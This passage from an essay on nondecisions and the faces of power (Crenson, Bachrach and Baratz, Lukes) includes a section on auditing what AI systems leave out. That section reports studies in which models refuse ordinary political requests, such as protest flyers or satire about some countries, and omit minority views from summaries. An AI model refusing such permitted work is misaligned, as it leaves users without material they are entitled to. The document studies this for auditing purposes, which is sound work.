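Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test what he had learned from the first two cities. Pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. This makes it less likely that Gary was an exception.

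Strong party organisations generally held the issue back, because clean air did not provide specific benefits that party bosses could trade for support. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, apparently because the party hoped to use the issue to gain influence with industry. Gary had both a powerful company and a strong party, so this finding makes it less likely that the party caused the delay there, although a general pattern cannot rule that out for a single city.

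Crenson also found that cities tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a prominent local concern. This is evidence against the pluralist view that different issues rise and fall independently. A researcher who studied only disputes over development might see several groups competing and miss that all of them were ignoring pollution.

The wider comparison has the same problem as Hunter's work, because it also relies on reputations. Leaders might infer that industry was powerful from the fact that nobody in their city ever challenged it. The missing issue would then help to explain the reputation, rather than the other way round. To test this, a researcher would need evidence of industry's reputation from before pollution could have become an issue.

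### Which missing events count

Polsby objected that for every event that occurs, infinitely many others do not, so a researcher needs some way to choose which of those to study. He would accept outcomes that many people in a community wanted but did not get, and he thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of finding these if people openly pursued them. He would not let outsiders choose outcomes that residents did not think important.

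Wolfinger agreed that there were endless possible nondecisions, and feared that researchers would choose the ones that suited their politics. Richard Merelman, who called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" in 1968, credited the pluralists with studying what people did and producing evidence. These critics wanted Bachrach and Baratz to meet the same standard.

Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers should look for grievances, both overt ones that people have already made a political issue and covert ones that remain outside politics but that an investigator can still observe. This answers much of Polsby's objection because it ties the missing event to what residents want. It also improves on his method by including people like the Springdale school administrators, who wanted something but did not openly pursue it.

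It is less clear how a researcher should find covert grievances. Wolfinger says that Bachrach and Baratz saw little use in directly questioning the people involved, who might be unaware of what had happened, want to hide it, or be preoccupied with their defeat. In 1963 the two suggested inferring people's reasons from detailed observation, as courts infer intent from behaviour. That is reasonable, but their Baltimore study did not show how to do it well. Private letters and diaries from the time would help, because people wrote them before a researcher could influence what they said.

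Wolfinger also raised a harder problem. If a theory predicts that poor residents will demand better housing and they do not, either someone has used power to stop them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which. Crenson's design largely solves this problem for Gary, because people in a similar city did act. Where no comparable place exists, Wolfinger's objection is much harder to answer. Lukes rightly says that power may have been exercised even when this is difficult to prove, but an investigator who claims that it was still has to provide the evidence.

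Bachrach and Baratz later had doubts about presuming agreement wherever a researcher finds no grievance. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they wrote that they had perhaps defined interests too narrowly by relying on what people themselves felt, and they credited Crenson and Lukes with seeing this. Their concession weakens the case for presuming agreement, but it makes it harder to say what evidence could show that a nondecision occurred when nobody complains.

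### Covert control and general bias

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that Bachrach and Baratz had confused covert control, in which someone quietly acts to keep an issue from decision, with a general bias in the way an institution works. Unlike covert control, which has a target, a general bias may hinder anyone, including the people in charge.

In the school example, the head's ruling on homework was his own act. But suppose the school also has an old rule that every new proposal needs unanimous support. That rule would block both the mother's proposal to cut homework and the head's proposal to increase it, so it favours whatever the school already does. An investigator who found that the rule had suppressed a complaint could not conclude that the head had suppressed it.

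Covert control and general bias also require different evidence. Letters, orders and testimony can reveal covert control, but to measure a general bias, an investigator has to compare what happens under different rules. A rule's effect may be surprising. Wolfinger notes, for example, that procedures that increase public participation can also help preserve inequality, and cites the referendum in which Californians repealed a fair housing law.

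Bachrach and Baratz replied that Debnam contradicted himself, because he said that researchers could observe acts of covert control by studying decisions but also called these acts non-events that nobody could observe. That may be a fair criticism of his wording, but it does not answer his main point. His distinction between particular acts of covert control and a general bias suggests a way out of the contradiction. Investigators should keep the two apart, because they can look for particular acts but cannot find a general bias in any single act.

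Debnam's criticism of Crenson is only partly convincing. He complained that comparing 51 cities reduced them to "little more than statistical artifacts". Such a comparison cannot show how an issue disappeared in any particular city, which is why Crenson's detailed work on Gary and East Chicago was necessary. But Debnam also thought inaction was relevant to community power only if it was intentional. This would exclude Gary unless someone found proof that U.S. Steel meant to keep pollution off the agenda. Lukes's test, whether the company could have known the effect of its silence, is more useful and still protects people from blame for effects they could not have foreseen.

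### Rules for explaining a missing issue

The following rules bring together what survives of these arguments:

1. Name the missing event. "A pollution law in Gary by 1949" is specific enough to investigate, whereas "concern for the environment" is not.
2. Show that some of the people affected had a grievance at the time.
3. Find a comparable place where the event did occur.
4. Trace the mechanism that stopped it, and say whether it was someone's act or a general bias.
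5. Rule out indifference and lack of means.

Researchers use the comparable place to estimate what would have happened without the suspected cause, so it should resemble the first place in everything else likely to affect the issue. They should choose it before they know the details of its politics, or they may pick a place that supports their theory.

Even a good comparison can fail if two causes were each enough to prevent the event. Suppose a factory owner and a mayor would each have blocked a pollution law without the other. Removing either one would have changed nothing, so an investigator who considered them one at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. Lukes holds that both exercised power in a sense, although neither changed the result. The investigator would need to compare places with only a hostile factory owner, only a hostile mayor, and neither.

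To trace the mechanism, a researcher has to find out why people kept quiet. Bachrach and Baratz illustrated the range of possible reasons with an imaginary Southern town that obeys a court order to desegregate. Officials fear punishment by the court, and businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates agree with the order, while others disagree but accept the court's right to make it. Other residents follow people they respect, or conform with little awareness of the issue. An observer would see the same compliance from all of them. In a study of silence, only some of these reasons would suggest that someone had suppressed a complaint.

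People may also stay silent because campaigning does not seem worth the effort. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that it can be rational for an individual to leave collective action to others. Suppose cleaner air would be worth $100 a year to each of a town's 10,000 residents, or $1 million in total, and would cost a factory $600,000 a year. A resident who spends $20 worth of time campaigning and raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000 can expect to gain only one cent in the first year. The factory has far more reason to fight, so pollution might never become an issue, even though it harms the town overall and nobody has threatened anyone.

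Comparison with a similar town can help here too. If its residents had just as little to gain individually and still organised, the effort of campaigning cannot fully explain why the first town's residents did not. The investigator should then check whether the second town had something the first lacked, such as a local newspaper, a union or a wealthy campaigner.

Michael Parenti, another critic of the pluralists, would have counted any widely felt deprivation as a "non-issue" if the people suffering it could not force a confrontation. That definition usefully draws attention to people with few resources, but it leaves out why they lack them. Residents who work long hours may be unable to attend meetings even if no official wants to exclude them. If the council moved its meetings to working hours after they began to complain, it may have done so to keep them out.

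### Local decisions on data centres

Local decisions about AI data centres raise this problem because negotiations may begin before residents hear of a project. A company may ask officials to sign a confidentiality agreement to hide its plans from competitors or keep land prices from rising. The agreement might also prevent residents from objecting while officials can still change their minds. The following example is invented to show how to investigate such a case, so it is not evidence of how often officials suppress these disputes.

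Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in Alder County. The county commissioners sign a confidentiality agreement in January and contract to sell the company public land in June. Residents learn the company's name and the project's water needs in September, at the building permit hearing. In neighbouring Birch County, officials publish the same information about a similar project in February. Hundreds of residents attend a meeting, and the county insists on a limit on water use before agreeing to sell any land.

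The missing event in Alder is a public discussion of water use before the land contract. The September hearing does not count, because the county had already committed to the sale. To show a grievance, the investigator should look for evidence from before September, such as complaints about failing wells. Angry speeches at the hearing would be weaker evidence, because the speakers may have formed their views only after campaigners contacted them.

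Birch is a useful comparison only if it is similar enough to Alder. If Birch's wells often run dry and Alder's do not, Birch's residents had more reason to object. The company may also have chosen Alder because it expected little opposition there. With only two counties, the investigator could easily mistake such differences for the effect of secrecy.

A larger study should begin with a list of all large data-centre applications in a region, including those that attracted no attention. Newspaper reports would be a poor starting point because they probably overrepresent disputed projects. For each application, the researcher could record when officials signed any confidentiality agreement, when residents learned the main facts, and whether the county could still refuse the project by then. Comparing projects that became public early with those that became public late would give a better estimate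 of the effect of secrecy, if the counties were otherwise alike.

The agreement would be the best evidence of the mechanism in Alder. The investigator should find out who proposed it, what it covered and what would happen to an official who broke it. If a commissioner had refused to answer a resident's question about water because of the agreement, that refusal would directly connect the agreement to the missing discussion. A state law that kept all companies' water use secret would instead be a general bias, and the investigator would have to study its effects across many counties.

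The timing would also help test the reasons officials gave for secrecy. If they only wanted to stop land prices rising, they could have published the water figures once the price was settled and before they signed the contract. If they kept the figures secret until the permit hearing, they would need another explanation. Protecting the company's plans from competitors might be one, but it would not necessarily justify hiding the total amount of water.

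Alder's residents may have wanted the project for its tax revenue. If they had learned everything while the county could still withdraw, and few had objected, that would be good evidence of agreement or indifference. The investigator should also check whether residents had a local newspaper and could attend the meetings. Without these, their silence would be much weaker evidence of agreement.

A county may keep the issue from decision even if it has signed no confidentiality agreement. As in Gary, officials might avoid asking about water because they expect the company to go elsewhere if they do. They might also discuss the data centre only as a source of jobs and tax revenue. Crenson's findings on business development suggest checking for this by comparing how often council minutes mention the project's economic benefits with how often they mention water, noise and electricity.

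## How to find what an AI system keeps off the agenda

An AI system can keep an issue from being decided by affecting which cases, facts and options people see. In the Alder County example, officials had to sign a confidentiality agreement to keep the data centre secret. An AI system may leave a complaint out of a page of text, and the councillors who read it may never know. But these omissions are in one way easier to study than Gary's silence about pollution. Crenson could not rerun Gary's history without U.S. Steel, whereas an investigator can give an AI system the same complaints a hundred times, change one instruction, and see which issues appear.

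### Where a system narrows the choice

An investigator should check which cases the system flags, which sources it retrieves, what its summaries leave out, which options it lists first, and which questions it refuses. The developer, the buyer or the state may have set the rule behind each of these, perhaps without knowing what it would exclude.

When an AI system flags cases, it affects which ones staff examine closely. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) lists public services that use AI to class children as "at risk" or to sort visa applications by their risk of fraud. If a council sets the score above which social workers see a family's file, it has chosen to exclude low-scoring families. It may not know which families these are, because the developer's model produces the scores.

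When a system searches the web, its provider largely determines which sources the user sees. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. Nine per cent were to news sources, and these were concentrated on a few outlets with a pronounced liberal leaning. Neither the leaning nor the quality of the news sources significantly affected users' satisfaction, so a provider that waits for complaints may never learn that sources are missing. To show that the systems excluded other outlets, a researcher would also need a list of the relevant articles the systems could have cited.

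A summary may leave something out because someone chose to exclude it in a written instruction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) prints a prompt that tells a model to write one consensus view "respecting the decision of the majority". The model counts who agrees and who disagrees, and if more than half agree, the final position is "agree". With 51 people in favour and 49 against, the reader would get a single view in favour. The prompt also asks for substantive arguments from all valid opinions, so the summary may include the minority's reasons, but it omits their conclusion.

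Listing an option last is milder than leaving it out, since people can read to the end of a list. For a tenant whose home is damp, the housing office's assistant might list opening the windows first, then ringing the repairs line, and requesting a formal inspection last. The county may have written that order into the assistant's instructions, or it may come from the text the supplier trained the model on, in which case perhaps nobody chose it. The county could shuffle the options at random and count how many tenants request an inspection under each order.

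An AI model may refuse questions because of state rules. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to the research institute CEIAS. Because the rules are broad, each company has to work out which questions its model should refuse, and a nervous company may refuse more than the regulator wants.

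### The steps of an audit

An audit of omissions or refusals has five steps:

1. List what could have appeared, using sources independent of the system, before looking at its output.
2. Run the system many times on the same material. Models often answer the same request differently, so a single omission may be chance.
3. Compare the results by group or topic, keeping the requests otherwise identical.
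4. Vary the wording, the language and the model.
5. Look for the cause by changing one instruction, data source or setting at a time and running the system again.

The audit depends entirely on the list of issues. If the investigator uses the same model to identify the issues in the complaints, it may miss the same ones it left out of the summary, and the audit won't detect the omissions.

### Audits of refusals

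Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, used records of earlier censorship to write 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew on Human Rights Watch reports, individually blocked Wikipedia pages, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They put the questions to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations. They compiled the list in June 2023, so it does not cover anything that became sensitive later.

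When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five others refused less than 3 per cent. Pan and Xu tested other explanations for this gap. If the Chinese text used in training were the main cause, the same model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer together on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the models from China were simply less capable.

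ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules took effect, had the lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models, at 10 per cent. This fits the view that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference, so Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation was the cause.

Counting refusals misses inaccurate answers that look complete, which give users less reason to look elsewhere than a refusal does. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for non-Chinese models, although two of the other Chinese models were also within that range.

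An accurate answer can also omit things selectively. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) measured omissions in models' descriptions of political figures, separating accusations from praise. For Chinese figures described in Spanish, on matters related to the UN's development goals, Claude's omission rate was 5.3 per cent for accusations and 26 per cent for praise. An audit that checked only for missing criticism would not have found the higher omission rate for praise.

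Models from outside China also refuse requests about some places more often than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and five that do not, such as Chile and the United Kingdom. It made seven requests about each of four leaders or institutions per place, repeated them five times per model, and collected 13,524 responses. When it asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones.

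The refusal rates depended heavily on how the request was worded. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion about the same authorities, the models refused 41 per cent of the time for both groups. An audit that used only those questions would have found no gap in refusals.

Comparing models showed that the gap was avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 per cent of requests for flyers and poems about permissive places and 59 per cent of those about restrictive ones, but GPT-5.2 refused both at almost the same rate (23 and 24 per cent) and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The figures for some models need checking, because the report's text and one of its tables do not match. For example, according to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused, but the table shows that it refused a quarter of the requests about Taiwan.

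Taiwan also doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that models pick up each country's speech laws. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for flyers and poems about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. The model may have treated Taiwan as a sensitive subject regardless of its laws.

An investigator shouldn't rely on the reason a model gives for refusing a request. When the Oversight Board tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused to produce a flyer about Turkey's president on the ground that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it produced the flyer every time the Board asked for one about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board could not determine what caused the difference. It tested the underlying models in English with the cloud providers' content filters switched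 off, so people who use the companies' own chatbots may see a different pattern.

A model's total refusal rate is a poor guide to whether it treats two sides alike. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models with paired prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused at similar rates, 21.1 and 22.2 per cent, but GPT-OSS-120B refused only one of the two prompts in 3.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 18 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B. Some unequal treatment may arise because one version of an imaginary conflict is less plausible to the model, rather than because of a bias towards a country. If so, developers would need to train the model to accept the stated scenario.

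Repeating a test in several languages can show whether a gap appears across languages or only in some. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer hateful, and counted unnecessary refusals. Text about political ideologies was among the most often refused in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Refusals on other subjects varied more by language. Religion, for instance, caused relatively few in Chinese.

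Tracing a gap to its cause is harder. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Chinese state media in the training of several American models, which could reproduce its distinctive phrases 3 to nearly 10 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore pass on a government's omissions without choosing to. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the auditor finds the internal features that become active when a model refuses, then alters them to see whether refusals change as predicted. This could show how the model produces a refusal, but the auditor would still need the developer's records to learn whether anyone intended it.

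### Audits of summaries

Governments increasingly use AI to summarise what the public tells them, and models tend to represent unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. It then scored, from 0 to 1, how well summaries by 18 models represented each opinion. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

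These gaps are small compared with the models' average scores of around 0.6, but they are unlikely to be caused by group size. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of unequal size, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. They also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and found gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Fewer than a tenth of the opinions picked out by either method were picked out by both, so an auditor who uses only one method will miss most of the people the other would find. The scores came from a model trained on human ratings, which agreed moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48).

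Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates in the European Parliament. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate, represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and served left-of-centre parties better. The gap between parties came mainly from omission rather than misreporting. Probably no one at the companies that built the models decided to ignore the middle of debates.

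Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no difference to these biases, so a buyer who reads a fair-sounding instruction in a system's settings should not assume that it works. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries considerably reduced the bias against the middle, but the gaps between parties and languages remained.

The UK government's tool Consult sorts consultation responses into themes, which officials can edit. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives it F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for agreement with human reviewers on a consultation about water, compared with 0.74 between the reviewers themselves. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses themes or adds wrong ones. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that in an earlier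 Scottish trial, reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses, and that their changes hardly affected the ranking of themes.

These results are encouraging for common themes. A theme that only a few people raise can disappear without affecting the ranking, so an auditor should ask for separate results on rare themes. The reviewers in Scotland also saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports a median review time of 23 seconds. As with the housing officers, some of their agreement may be due to the tool's influence.

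In Canada, the government used four models to find themes in 64,600 responses to its consultation on AI. Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) disputed the agreement described in the official report, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* found a divided public in the same submissions. Either the models or the officials who wrote the report may have understated the division. Comparing the models' original lists of themes with successive drafts of the report would show which.

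A better summary doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI policy that drew 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, and concluded that the comments had little effect on policy. Before blaming an AI summary for a council's inaction, an investigator should find out how often the council acted on complaints when it had no such summaries.

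### The missing complaints in the housing office

Suppose the housing office also uses its assistant to summarise complaints for the county council. Two people who have not seen the summary read all the complaints and list 60 separate issues. Tenants alone raised 20 of them, while landlords or staff raised the other 40, sometimes along with tenants. The summary includes 36 of the 40 (90 per cent) but only 8 of the 20 (40 per cent).

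Chance is a poor explanation. If the system had dropped 16 of the 60 issues at random, 12 or more of them would have been tenant-only issues about once in 12,000 trials. But a standard quality check might miss the problem. The summary included 44 of the 60 issues, so if it contained no invented ones, its F1 score would be 0.85.

The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as a preference for issues that many people mention. The investigator should therefore compare issues that came up equally often. Suppose the results are as follows:

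| How often the issue came up | Tenant-only issues included | Other issues included |
|---|---|---|
| Five complaints or more | 5 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Fewer than five | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All issues | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

At the overall rate of 90 per cent, the summary would have included 18 of the 20 tenant-only issues. If it had treated them like other issues of the same frequency, it would have included all five common ones and nine (60 per cent) of the 15 rare ones, or 14 in total. Frequency therefore explains four of the ten missing issues, leaving six unexplained.

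The investigator should then run the summary perhaps 50 times. If it omits different issues each time, the system is unreliable and the office should fix it, but no particular complaint is being held back. If it omits damp in 48 of the 50 runs, the investigator should look for a cause. The office's instructions to the assistant might include the line "prioritise issues confirmed by staff". If damp appears once the investigator removes that line, the line caused the omission, and the office's records should show who wrote it and why. If damp is still missing, the investigator can shuffle the complaints, translate them, or try another model.

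A repeated omission counts as a nondecision only if the missing issue challenges someone's interests or an existing policy, as a demand for costly damp repairs would and a misspelt street sign would not. The council must also have had the power to act on the issue and no other good source of information about it. If tenants can speak at council meetings, they can raise damp even if the summary omits it, which resembles the guarantee in Oberman's model. The county could test whether the summary matters by giving councillors the full list of 60 issues in randomly chosen months and counting how often they discuss damp.

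A nondecision can be a rule or practice as well as a choice, so the result need not be intended. But intention affects who is to blame. If a manager wrote the line about staff confirmation to keep reports of damp from reaching the council, that was covert control. If the manager wrote it to save paper, it created a general bias, and by Lukes's test the manager is still responsible if a simple check would have revealed it. Anyone who keeps the line after the investigator has reported the gap is choosing to do so.

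### Pre-emptive power

Zachary Tumin and Rasmus Edelmann argue in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (2025) that the three faces of power are no longer adequate for AI, because they all assume that human institutions create the setting for decisions and that this setting changes at a human pace. AI systems now find patterns, forecast events and recommend actions faster than people can follow. They exert what the paper calls "anticipatory influence" by shaping what people see and expect. This influence becomes "pre-emptive power", a fourth face, when a system or its operators can act on the forecasts in advance. By the time anyone visibly makes a decision, the system has already ruled out many outcomes. Tumin and Edelmann restated the claim in *AI Power at Tempo* in May 2026, placing this power "before any individual deliberates".

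Many of Tumin and Edelmann's examples fit the second face of power, such as which patients a clinician's screen marks as high-risk and which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. If a case sinks so low that nobody opens it, its ranking has kept it from being decided. Bachrach and Baratz already included decisions that stop a demand before anyone voices it, so acting early doesn't by itself make a new face. The setting is also still a human creation, since Tumin and Edelmann themselves write that AI systems always reflect earlier choices about design and control.

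Other examples may involve no power over anyone. A self-driving car that reroutes around traffic acts on a forecast, but it need not defeat or silence anyone. Without some test of who loses, nearly every useful prediction would count as power, and Wolfinger's objection to nondecisions would apply here too.

The strongest case for a fourth face is action taken before a grievance exists. Suppose the housing office's system predicts that a boiler will fail next winter and that three tenants would then organise a protest. In July, the office declines to renew their leases. Nobody has complained about the boiler, openly or privately, so Bachrach and Baratz's search for grievances would find nothing. The office also has not changed what anyone believes or wants, so the third face does not fit. A landlord could do the same on a hunch, but AI could make it practical in every building.

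This is a gap in Bachrach and Baratz's method, though a broader version of the second face can cover it. The office kept the boiler from becoming an issue for decision, but did so earlier than Bachrach and Baratz expected. "Pre-emptive power" is a useful name for this tactic, but the case for treating it as a separate face of power is weak.

The tactic does require different evidence. An investigator should ask for the system's forecasts, the score that triggers action, and a dated log of what the office did. Speed matters too, because a right to object is useless if the office acts before the tenant can learn of the forecast. Successful pre-emption also removes the evidence that would test the forecast. If the three tenants have left and no protest follows, the office can claim that its forecast was right, even if they would never have protested. To test its forecasts, the office would have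 to make them for many buildings, take no action in a randomly chosen subset, and count the protests there.

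## Preference-shaping and the idea of real interests

The housing office that refused to renew three leases prevented a protest without changing what its tenants wanted. The third face of power changes what people want. If the office had brought the same tenants to believe that a cold flat is normal in winter, they would not have wanted to protest. Lukes argued in 1974 that this is the most effective use of power, and that researchers who look only for conflict will miss it. His argument relies on the idea of real interests. Critics have attacked that idea ever since, and he has revised it considerably.

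### The argument of 1974

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can secure others' compliance by shaping what they want and believe, for example through schooling, the mass media or control of information.
2. Shaping of this kind can stop grievances from forming. The people affected may be unable to imagine an alternative, or may think the existing order natural or ordained by God.
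3. The absence of a grievance therefore does not prove that people genuinely agree.
4. To say that A has exercised power over B is to say that B would otherwise have thought, wanted or acted differently.
5. In an open conflict, B's resistance shows what B would otherwise have done. Where there is no conflict, an investigator needs other evidence.
6. The right standard is what B would choose under "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A's power. That choice reveals B's real interests.
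7. If B's present wants conflict with those interests, and something A did or failed to do explains why, A has exercised power over B even though B does not object.

The first three steps are hard to deny. Lukes even found support for them in Dahl's book on New Haven, which says that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as responding to them. But these steps establish only that people who do not complain may be either content or misled, and an investigator cannot use them to determine which. The argument gets beyond this point only at step 6, so it depends mostly on that step.

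Step 6 combines a factual prediction that B would choose differently without A's power with a value judgement that this choice would be the right guide to what is good for B. The prediction can be true even if the value judgement is false. Suppose that, without the school newsletters, parents would have wanted less homework. That would show that the head had influenced them, but less homework might still be worse for their children.

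Lukes thought that every view of power contains a value judgement about what people's interests are. In his rough scheme, a liberal equates people's interests with the policies they openly support, and a reformist also counts their submerged grievances. A radical holds that a system can make people want things that work against their interests. Dahl would fit the liberal position, Bachrach and Baratz the reformist one, and Lukes the radical one. This is a fair answer to the complaint that only the third dimension brings in values, though it does not show that the radical's values are right.

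### What would count as evidence

An investigator has to show what B would otherwise have wanted and how A prevented it. The first part was easy in Gary, since almost everyone agrees that people would rather not breathe poison, and East Chicago had acted against its air pollution. It is much harder for the Indian caste system, because an outsider who assumes that the lower castes would reject it if they were free to may be judging one culture by the values of another. Lukes raised this difficulty himself and proposed two places to look for evidence.

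He took the first from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who wrote in a Fascist prison about why people consent to a system that exploits them. Gramsci observed that a group may profess one view of the world and act on another. In "normal times" a subordinate group follows ideas borrowed from the group above it and shows its own outlook only occasionally, in its actions. Lukes doubted that every group has an outlook of its own waiting to emerge, but he thought investigators could learn a great deal from "abnormal times", when the apparatus of power weakens or disappears. Gramsci's example was the Church, which lost many followers when the French Revolution violently cut it off from them. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted in 1968, when the communist authorities relaxed their control.

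The French case also shows how this test can mislead. The revolutionaries not only removed the Church's influence but also closed churches and persecuted priests. Some people may have stayed away out of fear of the new rulers, and their absence would then be weak evidence of what they had believed under the old ones. An investigator therefore has to show that the old power weakened and that no new one took its place.

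The second place to look is at what people do in normal times when they get a chance to leave a subordinate position. Lukes cited M. N. Srinivas, who found that a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rituals of the Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top. Srinivas called this "Sanskritisation". It usually began after a group had acquired some wealth, and it was common even though the rules of caste forbade it. Lukes concluded that lower castes very often seize opportunities to rise, even though to an outsider everyone seems to agree on a fixed hierarchy.

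One could object that people who climb a hierarchy accept it. Lukes replied that the climbers' behaviour still contradicted the official doctrine that caste is hereditary and unchangeable. Their behaviour supports only the conclusion that they did not accept their own low rank. They may still have thought it proper that other people should rank below them.

He had better evidence from people who left the system. At various times, large numbers of Dalits, then called Untouchables, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality. B. R. Ambedkar led the best-known mass conversion, to Buddhism, in 1956. He had declared 20 years earlier that he could not accept Hinduism and keep his self-respect. Someone who changes religion to escape caste is rejecting the system as well as their own rank in it. The escape was often incomplete, because Indian Christians and Muslims kept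 caste divisions of their own.

The conversions alone do not show that anyone had shaped the converts' wants. The converts may always have hated the caste system and stayed silent because they were afraid or had no means of leaving. To establish the third face, an investigator also needs evidence that people once sincerely accepted their position, such as what they said in private at the time. Lukes accepted that such evidence can never be conclusive.

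### Who decides what people really want

Polsby had objected to the idea of real interests in 1963, before Lukes took it up. He argued that if analysts may decide what a class really wants, they can accuse the class of "false consciousness" whenever it disagrees with them. For example, an analyst who believes that socialism is in workers' interests could dismiss every election in which workers vote against it, and no result could prove the analyst wrong.

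Lukes answered that it is up to B to identify B's real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, for instance through democratic participation. This meets Polsby's objection only if the investigator says in advance what would count against the claim. If the lower castes had gained wealth, the vote and the chance to convert, but had gone on exactly as before, that should have counted as evidence that they agreed with the system. An analyst who then looked for a deeper deception would deserve Polsby's criticism.

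Bradshaw, whose 1976 article was the first published critique of the book, doubted that anyone could make such a choice. If we remove A's power over B, B's parents, neighbours and religion still influence what B wants. If we imagine those away too, we approach what Bradshaw called a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena", in which B is no longer a recognisable person who could choose. Lukes partly avoids this objection by requiring only "relative" autonomy. In the refusal experiment, officers who could not see the recommendation still had their training and their managers, and the comparison worked because only the recommendation differed. But an investigator cannot remove someone's upbringing the way they can hide a recommendation for a day.

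Ted Benton pressed the point in 1981 by asking how an investigator would know that enough of A's power had gone, and that a third party, C, had not begun to influence B instead. If B's wants would have changed only after a completely different upbringing, he asked, would the person who had them still be B? He also asked why choices made under autonomy, rather than under some other condition, should settle what B's interests are. Benton pointed out that the observer will be the one answering these questions, which means that B no longer decides what B's interests are, however good the observer's intentions.

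Benton called the resulting difficulty the paradox of emancipation. If outsiders respect what people now want, they have no grounds for trying to free them, but if they act on what people would want, they are imposing a power of their own. Social Theory Applied quotes the philosopher David West, who thought that Lukes had not escaped this paradox and that his view still lent support to "paternalistic interventions in people's lives". The same article adds that, in practice, it is hard to see how people could begin to free themselves if the powerful have shaped what they want.

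Lukes has a good answer to the practical worry. He argues that power of this kind never fully succeeds. He quotes the Black American writer W. E. B. Du Bois, who described a "double consciousness" in which people see themselves through the eyes of those who despise them. They are aware of doing so, which suggests that they have not entirely accepted what they see.

Lukes is less convincing about paternalism. In 1974 he considered whether A can exercise power over B for B's own good. He was attracted by the view that B always has an interest in autonomy, so that any control B resists must be against B's real interests. But this would make nearly all influence count as power. He preferred to say that A might exercise power in the short term, but that the power relation would end once B recognised where B's real interests lay. Lukes saw that tyrants could abuse this idea and relied on the demand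 for evidence to stop them. That is a weak safeguard while the evidence lies in the future, since a ruler can promise that people will be grateful later. The idea is less dangerous when an investigator uses it, because an investigator can describe people's interests without claiming any right to act on them.

A more promising reply to Benton draws on women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports that members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. The women reached this view themselves, and Lukes considers it compelling evidence, provided that no third source was putting pressure on them. The group itself is an obvious possible source of pressure. An investigator could compare groups with different organisers and aims. If their members changed their minds in much the same way, the organisers' opinions would be a less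 likely explanation.

One of Colin Hay's two criticisms in 1997 was that the theory is condescending, because it treats ordinary people as dupes and the academic as someone who can see their true interests. Lukes replied that "false consciousness" need only refer to the power to mislead, which includes plain censorship and disinformation. A critic can recognise that a government has hidden casualty figures, for example, without claiming special insight into truth. Lukes also accepts that people can go along with a norm while seeing it clearly. Susan Bordo, who writes about beauty standards, observes that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly what rewards they can expect.

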